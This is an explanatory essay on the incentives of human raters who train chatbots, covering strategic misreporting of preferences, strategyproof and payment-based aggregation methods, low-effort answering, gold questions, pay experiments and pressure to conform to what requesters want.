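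The two results differ because Wojtowicz and colleagues model a chatbot that chooses between two replies with the probabilities the scores imply, while the Borda result matters most for one that always gives the top-scoring reply. In the tax example, the lie would make the first kind of chatbot choose C over A 22% of the time, instead of never. If the two liars value B at 2, A at 1 and C at 0, lying lowers the average value to them of that chatbot's choices from 1.47 to 1.33. With a chatbot that always gives the top-scoring reply, lying raises the value from 1 to 2. Reinforcement learning usually pushes a chatbot towards high-scoring replies while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point, so the incentive to lie probably depends on how hard the developer optimises.

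### What a single strategic rater can do

Some training methods estimate each rater's preferences separately before combining them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies how raters could manipulate such methods. In its model, each of k raters judges replies by their features, giving each feature a personal weight, and compares n pairs of replies that the developer chose in advance. A strategic rater picks false weights and answers as if they were true. The raters care about what the finished chatbot does, and the developer wants to maximize their average satisfaction.

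Raters in this model can overstate a preference without giving any numbers, because the method infers a stronger preference from more consistent choices. Someone who picks the more cautious reply 95% of the time gets a larger weight on caution than someone who does so 60% of the time.

In their simplest example, one rater cares only about one feature, say frankness, and another only about a second, say caution. Reply a scores 1/2 on both features, while reply b scores 3/4 on frankness and 0 on caution. If both raters are honest, reply a gives them a total satisfaction of 1 and reply b gives 3/4, so the developer trains the chatbot to give reply a. But if the first rater pretends to dislike caution as much as they like frankness, reply a appears to be worth nothing to them, and its reported total falls to 1/2, below reply b's 3/4. The chatbot then gives reply b, which raises the first rater's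 satisfaction from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers the second's from 1/2 to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method designed to maximize the satisfaction of the least satisfied rater.

In the worst case, one rater who lies can do far more damage. Suppose all the raters but one want accurate replies, and the last slightly prefers a reply that is inaccurate but full of bullet points. Nobody actually cares about bullet points, so no honest answer counts against the last rater's false claim to love them. If this rater makes the claim as strongly as the method allows, the inaccurate reply is chosen and the group's total satisfaction falls almost to zero. This extreme example works because the other raters' preferences are so weak that all of them together count for no more than the strongest preference one rater can report.

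### What strategyproofness costs

A developer could use a strategyproof method, meaning one that raters cannot manipulate by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any such method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible satisfaction, however much data it uses. Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which holds that a strategyproof voting rule that can choose among three or more options must always follow one particular voter.

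Suppose a method always follows the first of five raters. This rater values one reply at 1 and a second at almost 1. The other four value the second reply at 1 and the first at almost nothing. The method picks the first reply, which has a total value of about 1, although the second has a total value of almost 5. Choosing the rater at random doesn't avoid the bound, because each rater might have a different favourite while all of them share a second choice.

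The loss may be much smaller for real disagreements. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's preferences from real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies, the last from 2,387 people. In all four cases, following one randomly chosen person's preferences lost only a limited share of the best achievable total utility. They prove that the loss can be almost complete when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose, but they didn't find that pattern in these data.

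### A median for learned preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions to get around their own impossibility result and propose a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of feature weights that best fits one rater's answers. The method calculates an MLE for each rater, with a margin of error. It then takes the median weight for each feature across raters, and repeats this for every combination of weights within those margins. It scores each chatbot by the set of medians least favourable to it and chooses the chatbot with the highest score.

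With probability at least 1 − δ, the most that rater i can gain by misreporting is

$$c\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where d is the number of features and c is a constant. The coverage coefficient κ_i is small when the rater's comparisons are varied enough to reveal their view of any chatbot that might result. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater therefore halves the possible gain. Some gain remains because the method never sees a rater's true weights. Someone who only slightly favours a feature might overstate it, in case random error makes the estimate negative.

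If the raters answer honestly, the chatbot's shortfall from the best achievable average satisfaction is at most

$$c\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} + c\,k\,\kappa^{*}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where κ* is the largest such coefficient among the raters for the best chatbot alone. The same bound holds if they lie in whatever way is best for them. The first term reflects the gap between the median and the average, and shrinks as raters join. The second grows with the number of raters. Ignoring the logarithms, a developer who doubles the number of raters needs four times as many comparisons from each to keep this term constant, and so eight times as many in all. When all the raters want the same thing, the first term disappears but the factor k remains, so the developer pays for protection that nobody needs. The bounds leave the constants unspecified, so they can't tell a developer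 how many comparisons a particular project requires.

The most restrictive assumption is that the chatbot can vary each feature without affecting the others. Training then raises or lowers each feature as far as possible, depending on whether its median weight is positive or negative. A rater who wants more of a feature gains nothing by exaggerating, because only the sign of the median matters, and pretending to want less can only hurt them. But the assumption rules out cases like the frankness example, where the franker reply was also less cautious. Such trade-offs are common, since a more thorough answer is usually longer. The guarantee is therefore unlikely to apply as it stands to a general-purpose chatbot.

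### Charging people for their influence

Another method from economics encourages honest reporting by charging people for the effect of their reports on others. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, each participant pays the amount by which their participation makes everyone else worse off.

In the frankness example, this removes the gain from lying. If the rater who cares about frankness is honest, the chatbot gives reply a. The other rater would have wanted a anyway, so the first rater is charged nothing and keeps a benefit of 1/2. If the first rater lies, the chatbot gives b and the other rater loses 1/2. The first rater then gets a reply worth 3/4 but pays 1/2, which leaves 1/4. Honest raters sometimes pay too. The rater who cares about caution owes 1/4 for steering the chatbot away from b, which the first rater prefers.

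Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply the idea to groups that share one chatbot, such as hospitals in the same city. They show that without charges, a group can nearly always gain by misreporting, for example by understating how much it likes its least favourite reply. With VCG-style charges, each group does best by reporting its preferences and size truthfully. Sun and colleagues tested this on Llama-2, an open language model, with two simulated groups, one wanting harmless replies and the other funny ones. A group that overstated its size or its disagreement with the other group got a model it liked better, but the charges outweighed the gain.

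Calculating a group's charge exactly requires training another model without that group, so ten groups would need ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The developer can reuse versions of the model saved during training, but this weakens the guarantee of honesty. The developer can also stop the extra runs early, but then some groups may receive money instead of paying it.

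Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, apply charges to a setting closer to ordinary rating work. Raters report how strongly they favour each possible answer by assigning the answers probabilities that sum to one, and each rater wants the combined result to be close to their own view. The scheme then charges each rater an amount that makes a truthful report their best choice. They have in mind something like online reviews, where people give extreme scores to pull the overall rating towards their own opinion.

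Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they are "often impractical in real-world applications". This is a strong objection for paid raters, because a requester would have to estimate how much money each rater's wishes for the chatbot are worth to them. The requester would then have to deduct money from the wages of people who answered honestly but whose answers happened to change the result. The objection is much weaker for hospitals or company departments that already share the cost of a model and can say what a better one is worth to them. Peer prediction also pays for honesty, but it is mainly meant for raters who don't care how the model turns out.

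### Who is likely to do this

There appears to be no documented case of raters misreporting their preferences to steer a chatbot. The closest may be one contractor who chose the worst answers on purpose. Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate the problem with labelers who "might" promote their own views, and Park and colleagues use online reviews. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that raters don't do this, because a developer who sees unusual answers usually can't tell whether the rater is lying or has unusual tastes.

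Anonymous raters have little to gain from misreporting. If 1,000 people score the same question and one reports 10 instead of 6, the average moves by 0.004. Exaggerating still helps slightly, so a rater who risked nothing might do it. But raters who ignore the guidelines may lose the work, and even a small risk of that would outweigh such a small effect on the chatbot.

A panel of five experts is more exposed to this kind of steering. One member who reports 10 instead of 6 moves the average by 0.8, and may have a professional interest in what the chatbot tells people about medicines or the law. Experts also know more about how the developer will use their scores. But colleagues who can see the scores may ask an outlier to explain them, which anonymous raters never have to do. Using the median has little downside here, and it would remove the reward for exaggeration on any single scale.

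Organised groups can have a large effect even when each member has little influence. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) use the term algorithmic collective action for users who coordinate changes to shared data to steer a model. They note that real campaigns usually split into several groups with different sizes and tactics, and these groups can interfere with each other. In the experiments of *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), on text classifiers and recommender systems, a group acting alone sometimes achieved its goal, but a second group acting at the same time made it up to 75% less effective. Neither paper studied raters training a chatbot.

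Ordinary users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down can organise more easily than contractors, since anyone can join and they choose their own questions. In simulations on votes from LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) raised a model's ranking just by adding comparisons in the language where it already did best. Developers may give clicks limited weight for reasons other than manipulation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chatbot in public use, found that users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Training directly on clicks would have rewarded flattery, so the developers used them only as an extra score when ranking candidate replies. A campaign of false clicks would have less effect on a chatbot trained this way.

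## Payment by the task and low-effort answers

Few raters have much to gain from steering a chatbot, but nearly all care what they earn per hour. If a requester pays 20 cents per comparison, a rater who spends 60 seconds reading both replies earns $12 an hour, and one who glances at them for 15 seconds earns $48. Paying only for correct answers would not remove the incentive to hurry. If careful reading gives the right answer 70% of the time and a glance gives it 50% of the time, the careful rater would earn $8.40 an hour and the hasty one $24.

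### Satisficing

In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick described low-effort answers to questionnaires as satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for something good enough. Answering well takes four steps: understanding the question, searching memory for relevant information, combining it into a judgment, and turning the judgment into one of the available answers. In weak satisficing, people go through all four steps carelessly and stop at the first answer that seems acceptable. In strong satisficing, they skip the search and the judgment, and pick something that looks reasonable or answer at random.

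A weakly satisficing rater might read both replies, find the first fluent and sensible, and never check the arithmetic in either. On a scale from one to seven, the same rater might give a five to any reply without an obvious fault. Strong satisficing includes choosing the longer reply without reading it, giving every reply the same score, and always answering "about the same". Weak satisficing lowers competence, but the answers are still sincere because the rater reports what they think. Strong satisficing also removes sincerity, because the rater hasn't formed an opinion to report.

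Krosnick argued that satisficing becomes more likely as a task gets harder, and less likely as people's ability and motivation rise. All three factors can encourage satisficing when people rate chatbot replies, because the replies may be long and technical, the rater may know little about the subject, and payment by the task rewards speed.

### What low effort does to a majority

Suppose a share e of raters work and are each right with probability p, while the rest answer at random. The probability that a randomly chosen rater is right is then

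$$p' = e\,p + \frac{1-e}{2}$$

With p = 0.7 and e = 0.6, competence falls to 0.62. A majority of five such raters is right with probability 0.717, compared with 0.837 if all five had worked. The requester would need 17 such raters to match five careful ones. Low effort multiplies the margin over one half by e, so the number of raters needed grows roughly as 1/e². If only 30% work, the requester needs about eleven times as many raters as if they all worked.

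Random answers therefore mean that a majority vote needs more raters to be reliable. But adding raters may not help if the low-effort raters share a habit. Suppose the same 40% always choose the longer reply, which is the better one in half of all pairs. Each vote is still correct 62% of the time on average. But where the longer reply is worse, only the careful raters can be right, and each vote is correct with probability 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42. On those pairs the majority is likely to be wrong, and adding raters makes it more likely to be wrong.

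| What the other 40% of raters do | One rater | Five raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work like the rest | 0.70 | 0.837 | above 0.999 |
| Answer at random | 0.62 | 0.717 | 0.99 |
| Choose the longer reply, better in 50% of pairs | 0.62 | 0.654 | 0.53 |
| Choose the longer reply, better in 60% of pairs | 0.66 | 0.715 | 0.62 |

In the last row, the shortcut is more accurate than guessing, so the average rater is more accurate than in the second row, but the large panel is still far less accurate. With p = 0.7, if more than about 29% of raters use the same shortcut, a large panel tends to choose wrongly on the pairs where the shortcut misleads.

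The two kinds of low effort also affect a reward model differently. Suppose 70% of careful raters prefer a short reply to a long one. If 40% of all raters answer at random, the short reply's share of the votes falls to 62%. The gap between the reward model's scores for the two replies narrows from 0.85 to 0.49, but the short reply still scores higher. If those 40% always choose the longer reply, the short one gets 42% of the votes and the reward model scores it below the long one. Training a chatbot with that reward model would push it towards longer replies.

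### Gold questions

A requester can restore the reward for effort by mixing in gold questions, whose answers are already known, and penalising mistakes on them. Let g be the share of gold questions, L the penalty for a wrong answer to one, and c the cost of the extra effort per question. A rater who cannot tell which questions are gold and who guesses instead of working saves c, but becomes more likely to pay the penalty. The rater does better to work if

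$$g\left(p-\tfrac12\right)L > c$$

With 10% gold questions and p = 0.7, the penalty must exceed 50 times the cost of effort. If raters value their time at $12 an hour, the 45 seconds that a glance saves are worth 15 cents. The penalty must then exceed $7.50, which is more than the pay for 37 comparisons.

That penalty would also hurt careful raters, who get 30% of the gold questions wrong. They would lose 22.5 cents per comparison on average, more than the 20 cents they earn. Adding gold questions allows a smaller penalty but applies it more often, so their expected loss stays at one and a half times the cost of effort. Gold questions that careful raters almost always get right are better. If careful raters succeed 95% of the time and guessers half the time, a penalty of $3.33 is enough, and careful raters lose less than 2 cents per comparison. But if the questions are so easy that a glance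 gets 80% of them right, the penalty must rise to $10, because the gap in accuracy between careful and hasty answers is smaller.

Shah and Zhou (2014) point out in *Double or Nothing* that crowdsourcing platforms generally let requesters withhold payment but not fine people. In practice the penalty is usually a lost bonus, a rejected task or the loss of future work. Losing a job easily costs more than $7.50, so the threat can be strong enough, but a requester needs many gold answers to apply it fairly. If the requester drops everyone who gets fewer than 13 of 20 gold questions right, 13% of random guessers stay and 23% of careful raters lose their work. With a pass mark of 60 out of 100, these errors fall to about 3% and 1%, but if 10% of comparisons are gold, each rater must first finish 1,000 comparisons, which takes nearly 17 hours of careful reading.

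### Attention checks

An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it answers correctly, such as an instruction to choose the second option, placed in the middle of a reply. It catches people who click without reading. Someone who guesses between two options passes three checks with probability 1 in 8, and five with probability 1 in 32.

These checks don't detect weak satisficing. A rater who reads every word but never tests a claim will pass all of them, so a penalty for failing gives that rater no reason to think harder. In the inequality above, the accuracy gap between careful and careless readers is zero. Raters may also learn what checks look like and slow down only for those. The easiest way to avoid effort now is to paste the question into a chatbot, which may pass checks that random clicking would fail.

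### Experiments with pay

In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts published an early field experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where requesters post small paid tasks. As Watts described it in a lecture covered by The Penn Gazette, workers earned different rates for putting shuffled traffic-camera images, shot two seconds apart, back in order. Those on higher rates did more work, but no more accurately. They also thought the work was worth more, which may be why better pay did not motivate them to take more care. Mason and Watts found that a quota, which pays for reaching a set amount of work, produced better work for less money than an equivalent payment for each piece.

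*The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (2013) reports that on Mechanical Turk, the size of a quality-dependent payment alone made no difference to quality or effort. When people did two similar tasks in a row, quality and effort rose if the second task paid more than the first and fell if it paid less. The bonuses ranged from 4 to 32 cents on top of a base payment of one cent, and every group was offered a bonus. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, suggest that even the smallest bonus may have drawn as much effort as people could give.

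Ho and colleagues then ran a series of randomised experiments on the same platform. They asked 1,000 workers to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words to which they had added 20 spelling mistakes. Everyone's base payment was 50 cents. Some workers could also earn a dollar for finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, some received the extra dollar whatever they did, and some were offered no bonus.

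Both bonuses led workers to find about 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus. The conditional bonus cost 97 cents per worker in total, compared with $1.50 for the other. In later rounds that varied its terms, targets of 25% and 75% worked about equally well, but asking for everything the others had found gave no clear improvement. A 5-cent bonus had little effect, and each extra dollar of bonus was associated with 1.4 more mistakes found.

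In the first experiment, Ho and colleagues also told half of the workers that they would receive the base payment if they found a single mistake, and placed a mistake near the top of every article. Among workers with no bonus, those given this guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those who were not. Workers on Mechanical Turk know that a requester can reject their work, which means they lose the payment and their approval rating falls, so they seem to treat even a flat payment as conditional on quality. This may also explain why an unconditional bonus helped, since it gave workers more to lose.

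Bonuses didn't improve performance on every task. When workers judged whether pairs of images were identical, those offered a conditional bonus did better than all the other groups, including one that received the same maximum payment unconditionally. For copying out handwriting, a bonus made no significant difference overall, perhaps because workers without one already got 95% of the words right. A bonus also didn't help workers transcribe speech in heavy accents, although those without one got only 75% of the words right.

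Ho and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether extra effort improves the work. Each additional minute was associated with 0.42 more spelling mistakes found and 0.17 more image pairs judged correctly. Time and quality were not significantly related for handwriting or speech. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend that requesters run a small pilot at flat pay and compare the time each person takes with the quality of their answers. The link between time and quality is weaker evidence than the randomised comparisons, because people who take longer may differ in other ways.

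The same pilot would be useful for AI ratings, where its result probably varies by question. Checking a date or running code takes time and often settles the question, so a bonus could help. More time may do little to improve a judgment about whether a joke is in good taste. Where it does little, careful and hasty raters are about equally accurate, so no penalty can satisfy the condition for gold questions.

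### Paying people to admit that they are unsure

Shah and Zhou address a different source of error. A worker paid for each answer will answer every question, including those they know nothing about. Shah and Zhou add an "I'm not sure" button and look for a payment rule that makes workers press it when their confidence falls below a threshold T.

Their method multiplies scores on the gold questions. A correct answer multiplies the worker's payment by 1/T, a skipped question leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to the minimum, which can be zero. If a worker is right with probability q, answering multiplies their expected payment by q/T, so the worker does best to answer exactly when q exceeds T. Shah and Zhou prove that no other payment rule gives this incentive while also paying only the minimum to someone whose every attempted gold answer is wrong.

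A simpler scheme adds up a payment for each gold question answered correctly and a share T of that payment for each one skipped. It also makes skipping worthwhile when workers are unsure, but it pays more to workers who don't try. The table shows the expected payment with three gold questions, two possible answers to each, T = 0.75 and a maximum of 80 cents.

| What the worker does | Payments added | Payments multiplied |
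|---|---|---|
| Guesses every answer | 40 cents | 10 cents |
| Skips every question | 60 cents | 34 cents |
| Answers all, 70% likely to be right on each | 56 cents | 27 cents |
| Answers all, 90% likely to be right on each | 72 cents | 58 cents |

Under either scheme, lazy workers earn more by skipping than by guessing. The requester still pays them something, but their guesses no longer enter the data. In preliminary experiments covering over 900 worker-task pairs on Mechanical Turk, Shah and Zhou found that error rates dropped substantially, often by half or more, for the same or less money.

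The multiplied payment is harsh on good workers. Someone with a 90% chance of answering each of three gold questions correctly gets nothing 27% of the time. The method also needs questions with a definite answer that the requester already knows, so it suits checking facts better than judging tone. Peer prediction is meant to reward quality without known answers. In *Designing Incentives Inexpert Human Raters*, tying pay to predictions of other workers' answers improved accuracy, but it can also reward people for saying what they expect others to say.

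### Pay, time limits and rejection in AI rating

Much of the recent evidence about AI raters comes from surveys and interviews. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity, is based on a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15 of them, carried out between April and July 2025. Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced the results that September. The workers reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. The organisers recruited them through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may be over-represented. Data workers also do many jobs besides rating.

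Most of these workers are employees paid by the hour, but a time limit on each task can make this close to payment by the task. Of the workers surveyed, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. A worker at Telus, a contractor that rates Google's products, described having five minutes to check a video that could last three hours. If the check took ten minutes, the worker said, only five were paid. At the median wage of $15 an hour, that reduces pay to $7.50 an hour.

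Other projects pay nothing for a task that runs out of time. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews, many with people working for Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. Some said that after the allotted time they could either give up or continue at a lower rate, and that they lost all payment if the extra time ran out too. One worker in the United States spent two hours reworking a document and faced getting nothing because they could not find one remaining fault. Near such a deadline, a worker is better off submitting any answer than none if the platform might accept it.

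Rejection and suspension are also common. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 31% of workers said that an employer had suspended them, and 88% of these received no pay during the suspension. Only 14% found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. This could either raise or lower effort, as a model by Ho and colleagues helps to explain. In it, a worker chooses the quality of work q that maximises

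$$U(q) = w\,\Pr(\text{base}\mid q) + b\,\Pr(\text{bonus}\mid q) - c(q)$$

where w is the base payment, b is the bonus and c(q) is the cost of producing that quality. The probabilities are the worker's own beliefs.

Not knowing how good the work must be can make workers try harder. In one of Ho and colleagues' experiments, workers who had to find 25% of the mistakes others found caught 1.9 more mistakes on average than workers who had to find five, although 25% of all 20 mistakes is also five. The first group didn't know how many mistakes there were and may have aimed higher to be safe. But if rejections look arbitrary, workers may believe that better work barely changes their chance of being paid. The first two terms then hardly depend on q, and the worker does best with the answer that takes the least effort and might pass. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that managers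 avoided the work of handling appeals by advising people to raise their average with more good work.

Raters may also sacrifice quality for speed when supervisors can measure speed more easily. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reprints a report by the journalist Varsha Bansal, who interviewed ten current and former raters of Google's AI at the contractor GlobalLogic. One said that the time allowed for each task, which involved reading, fact-checking and rating about 500 words or more, had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. Another said that a supervisor had told her to "just get the numbers done". Google replied that the ratings are one of many measures it combines to assess how well its systems work, and that they don't directly affect its algorithms or models.

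Bansal also reports that in December 2024 Google stopped letting contractors on its Gemini chatbot skip prompts for lack of expertise. Contractors had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. Shah and Zhou's payment rule instead encourages raters to skip questions they are unsure about. If three raters who know a subject are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right with probability 0.896. Adding two raters who know nothing about the subject and have to guess lowers that probability to 0.824. A requester could avoid this loss by reading the notes and setting aside the guessers' ratings.

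These accounts describe pressure to hurry, but they don't measure how accurate the ratings were, so we can't use them to work out what share of AI raters work carefully. Many of the workers said they took pride in getting answers right, and more than 60% of those surveyed at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on because the time was too short. Conditions also differ between projects. The higher pay reported on OpenAI's Project Lily gives workers more to lose, but it encourages careful work only if they could lose the job for careless work.

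### Raters who care about the verdict

People may also avoid effort when they want the panel to be right, because one vote is less likely to decide the result in a larger panel. If everyone else works and is right 70% of the time, a rater who works instead of guessing raises the panel's accuracy by 8.4 percentage points in a panel of three, 2.1 points in a panel of eleven, and less than 0.0003 points in a panel of 101. Economists call this reliance on other people's work free riding.

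*A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Koriyama and Szentes, 2009) studies how much harm it does when committee members leave the gathering of evidence to others. In its model, each member decides whether to pay for a piece of evidence, and the committee then makes the best decision it can from all the evidence. Up to a certain committee size, every member pays. In larger committees, some members may pay nothing and others may pay only some of the time. Members weigh the cost against their own benefit from a better decision and ignore the benefit to everyone else, so they gather less evidence than would be best for the group.

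Committees can therefore be too large, but the loss is small. Koriyama and Szentes prove that, in every equilibrium, any committee larger than the best size does better than a committee two members below it. In one example, the best committee for a society of 100 people has 12 members, so a committee of 100 still does better than one of 10. As the committee grows, each member who sometimes gathers evidence does so less often, but there are more such members, and the total evidence does not fall sharply.

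The proof assumes that the value of each further piece of evidence falls rapidly, in a particular way. This assumption fails when each piece is a yes or no of equal strength. If one rater has already judged a pair of replies and both answers were equally likely beforehand, a second judgment cannot improve the verdict, because it either agrees or produces a tie. A rater who knows that exactly one other person has done the work therefore has no reason to do any, even if it takes no effort. Raters who only choose between two replies are in this position. The assumption can hold if the evidence varies in strength, or if some raters find no evidence either way and the rest are accurate enough. Letting raters report their confidence or skip a question may therefore help here too.

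Other models give different answers about very large groups. Koriyama and Szentes describe César Martinelli's finding that a large committee can still be almost certain to be right if gathering a little evidence takes almost no effort, because many members each contribute a little. They object that gathering evidence often takes a fixed amount of time or effort, as when a juror has to sit through a trial even without listening. Judging a long document is similar, since a rater learns little about its accuracy without reading most of it. Martinelli also found that if gathering evidence takes every member at least some minimum time or effort, nobody does it in a large enough electorate.

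The voting rule also affects effort. Nicola Persico showed that a rule requiring strong agreement is best only when members' evidence is accurate enough. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and harmful and harmless replies are equally common, a rater's vote decides the outcome 42% of the time under majority rule, but only 29% of the time if all three must agree to remove a reply. If the raters are right 90% of the time, a rater's vote decides the outcome 18% of the time under majority rule and 41% of the time if all three must agree.

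All of these models assume that members benefit when the group is right. Most paid raters don't, so a requester whose payment ignores quality can't count on the loss being as small as in Koriyama and Szentes's model. A bonus for the whole panel would give raters a stake in the verdict but would also lead to free riding. In a panel of eleven, working instead of guessing raises a rater's own accuracy by 20 percentage points and the panel's by about two. A bonus for a correct verdict would have to be about ten times as large as a bonus for a rater's own correct answers to give the same incentive to work.

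## Giving the answer the requester seems to want

Paying for good answers gives raters a reason to work, but the requester usually decides which answers are good. A rater can therefore put effort into working out which reply the requester will accept instead of which reply is better.

Suppose a comparison pays 20 cents, and a rater prefers the franker of two replies but suspects that the requester likes the cautious one. If the rater sees a 10% chance that the requester will reject the frank answer and no chance of rejection for the cautious one, answering honestly costs an expected 2 cents. Losing access to the work would cost far more. A data worker earns $435 a week at the median wage and hours that AWU-CWA and TechEquity found. If a lost job takes ten weeks to replace, and each unwelcome answer adds a 1 in 10,000 risk of losing it, honesty costs an expected 43 cents more, over twice what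 the comparison pays. Attention checks won't catch a rater who picks the cautious reply to avoid these losses, because the rater has read both replies carefully.

### How raters learn what the requester wants

Requesters tell raters much of what they want directly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT, OpenAI's early RLHF model. OpenAI trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, OpenAI prioritized helpfulness while collecting training data, but told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A contractor who followed both instructions faithfully could therefore choose one reply during training and the opposite one during evaluation.

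Raters learn the requester's taste from gold questions that include matters of taste. Suppose a requester sets 20 gold questions and drops anyone who gets fewer than 13 right. Twelve are about facts, and in the other eight the more cautious reply counts as right because the requester's staff preferred it. A rater who honestly prefers the franker reply all eight times can score at most 12 and is dropped, even with every factual question right. A rater who has noticed the pattern and always picks the cautious reply needs to get only five of the twelve factual questions right. Raters will notice the pattern quickly if the requester also shows them their mistakes.

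Screening can shift the verdict even if nobody misreports. Suppose half the candidates prefer cautious replies, as the staff do, and agree with the staff on 85% of comparisons, while the other half prefer franker ones and agree on 65%. If candidates must match the staff on at least 15 of 20 test comparisons, 93% of the first group pass and 25% of the second. The cautious group then makes up 79% of the raters. On a question that divides the two groups, a panel of five chooses the cautious reply 94% of the time, although the candidates were evenly split.

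It is unclear how much OpenAI's screening of candidate raters for agreement changed the InstructGPT results. The contractors who passed agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same suppliers, whom OpenAI did not screen, agreed 77.3% of the time and had similar preferences between models, so screening doesn't seem to have made the first group unusually uniform. That was in 2022, and developers may screen raters differently now.

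Agreement figures are hard to interpret in any case. Two independent raters would agree 72.6% of the time if each picked the better reply about 84% of the time. They would agree just as often if each picked the reply that the instructions favour at the same rate, whether or not it was better.

### Bonuses for matching other raters

A requester who doesn't know the right answers can pay a bonus to raters who agree with the others. Suppose a rater prefers answer A but expects 70% of the other raters to choose B, and the bonus depends on matching one of them picked at random. Reporting B earns the bonus with probability 0.7, and reporting A with probability 0.3. If the bonus is 10 cents, answering honestly costs the rater 4 cents on average. The rater earns more by reporting A only if they expect more than half of the others to choose it, however sure they are that A is better.

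Raters who expect most people to share their view lose nothing by being honest, so the bonus does most damage when a rater's honest impression is unusual. The raters in the earlier example expect one reply in twenty to be harmful and read replies correctly 70% of the time. When a reply looks harmful to one of them, the chance that it looks harmful to another is only 34%, so the rater does better to answer "harmless", even if the requester asks only how the reply looks. The bonus gives these raters no reason to report a harmful impression unless more than 30% of replies are harmful.

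Matching also rewards any habit that raters know they share. If everyone expects the others to choose the longer reply, everyone who chooses it gets the bonus, and nobody gains by switching. This is a Nash equilibrium even if every rater privately prefers the shorter reply. The requester then sees unanimous agreement but learns nothing from it about quality.

A matching bonus is safer when doing the task well is the easiest way to match. Ho and colleagues paid proofreaders for finding spelling mistakes that other workers had also found, which would be hard to guess without reading the article. It is much easier to guess which of two replies most people would like.

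### The yes-men model

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) studies a similar problem in firms. It shows that workers have a reason to conform to their supervisors' opinions when pay depends on the supervisor's subjective evaluation. The incentive comes from the firm's need to make them work, so it can arise even if they are not timid or eager to flatter.

Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* describes a boss who wants to estimate some number. An employee can estimate it too, more accurately the harder they work, and the boss has a rougher estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can reward effort only by comparing the employee's estimate with the boss's own or with those of other employees. The employee then gains by finding out what the boss thinks, which does nothing to improve the estimate.

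A simple version with bell-shaped errors gives the size of the effect. Suppose a rater and a requester each score a reply from 0 to 100, and the rater's pay falls with the square of the gap between the two scores. The rater has a private estimate S of the reply's quality and a guess H about the score the requester has in mind. If nobody knows anything else about the reply beforehand and all the errors are independent, the rater does best to report

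$$wS + (1-w)H, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_H^2}{\sigma_H^2+\sigma_S^2+\sigma_B^2}$$

where σ_S, σ_B and σ_H are the typical errors in the rater's estimate, the requester's estimate and the rater's guess about the requester. If the rater has no idea what the requester thinks, σ_H is very large, w is close to 1 and the report is honest. If the rater knows exactly, w is zero and the rater simply repeats the requester's opinion.

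With typical errors of 3 points for the rater, 4 for the requester and 5 for the guess, w is one half. Combining the requester's score with an honest report would cut its typical error from 4 points to 2.4. Combining it with the shaded report cuts the error only to 3.3, even if the requester knows about the shading and allows for it. In this model, shading multiplies the benefit of consulting the rater, measured by the fall in squared error, by exactly w.

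Adding raters does not remove the shading. If many raters each put half the weight on a guess about the requester's score, their average ends up halfway between the truth and that score. A requester whose score is 4 points too high will get an average about 2 points too high, and may take that average as independent support.

The formula also implies that less competent raters conform more. If the rater's typical error rises from 3 points to 12, w falls from 0.5 to 0.14. This may matter in practice because 87% of workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity said their employers regularly assigned them tasks without adequate training.

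Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to drop incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. In rating work, however, flat pay encourages low effort. The boss in the model could also hide their opinion until the employee has reported, but a requester can't hide everything in a guide that raters need to follow. Overcoming Bias points out that real bosses usually make their opinions plain, and suggests they do so because their own superiors judge them by whether their staff agree with them. A team leader at a contracting firm could have the same motive if the client checks how closely the team's ratings match the client's own.

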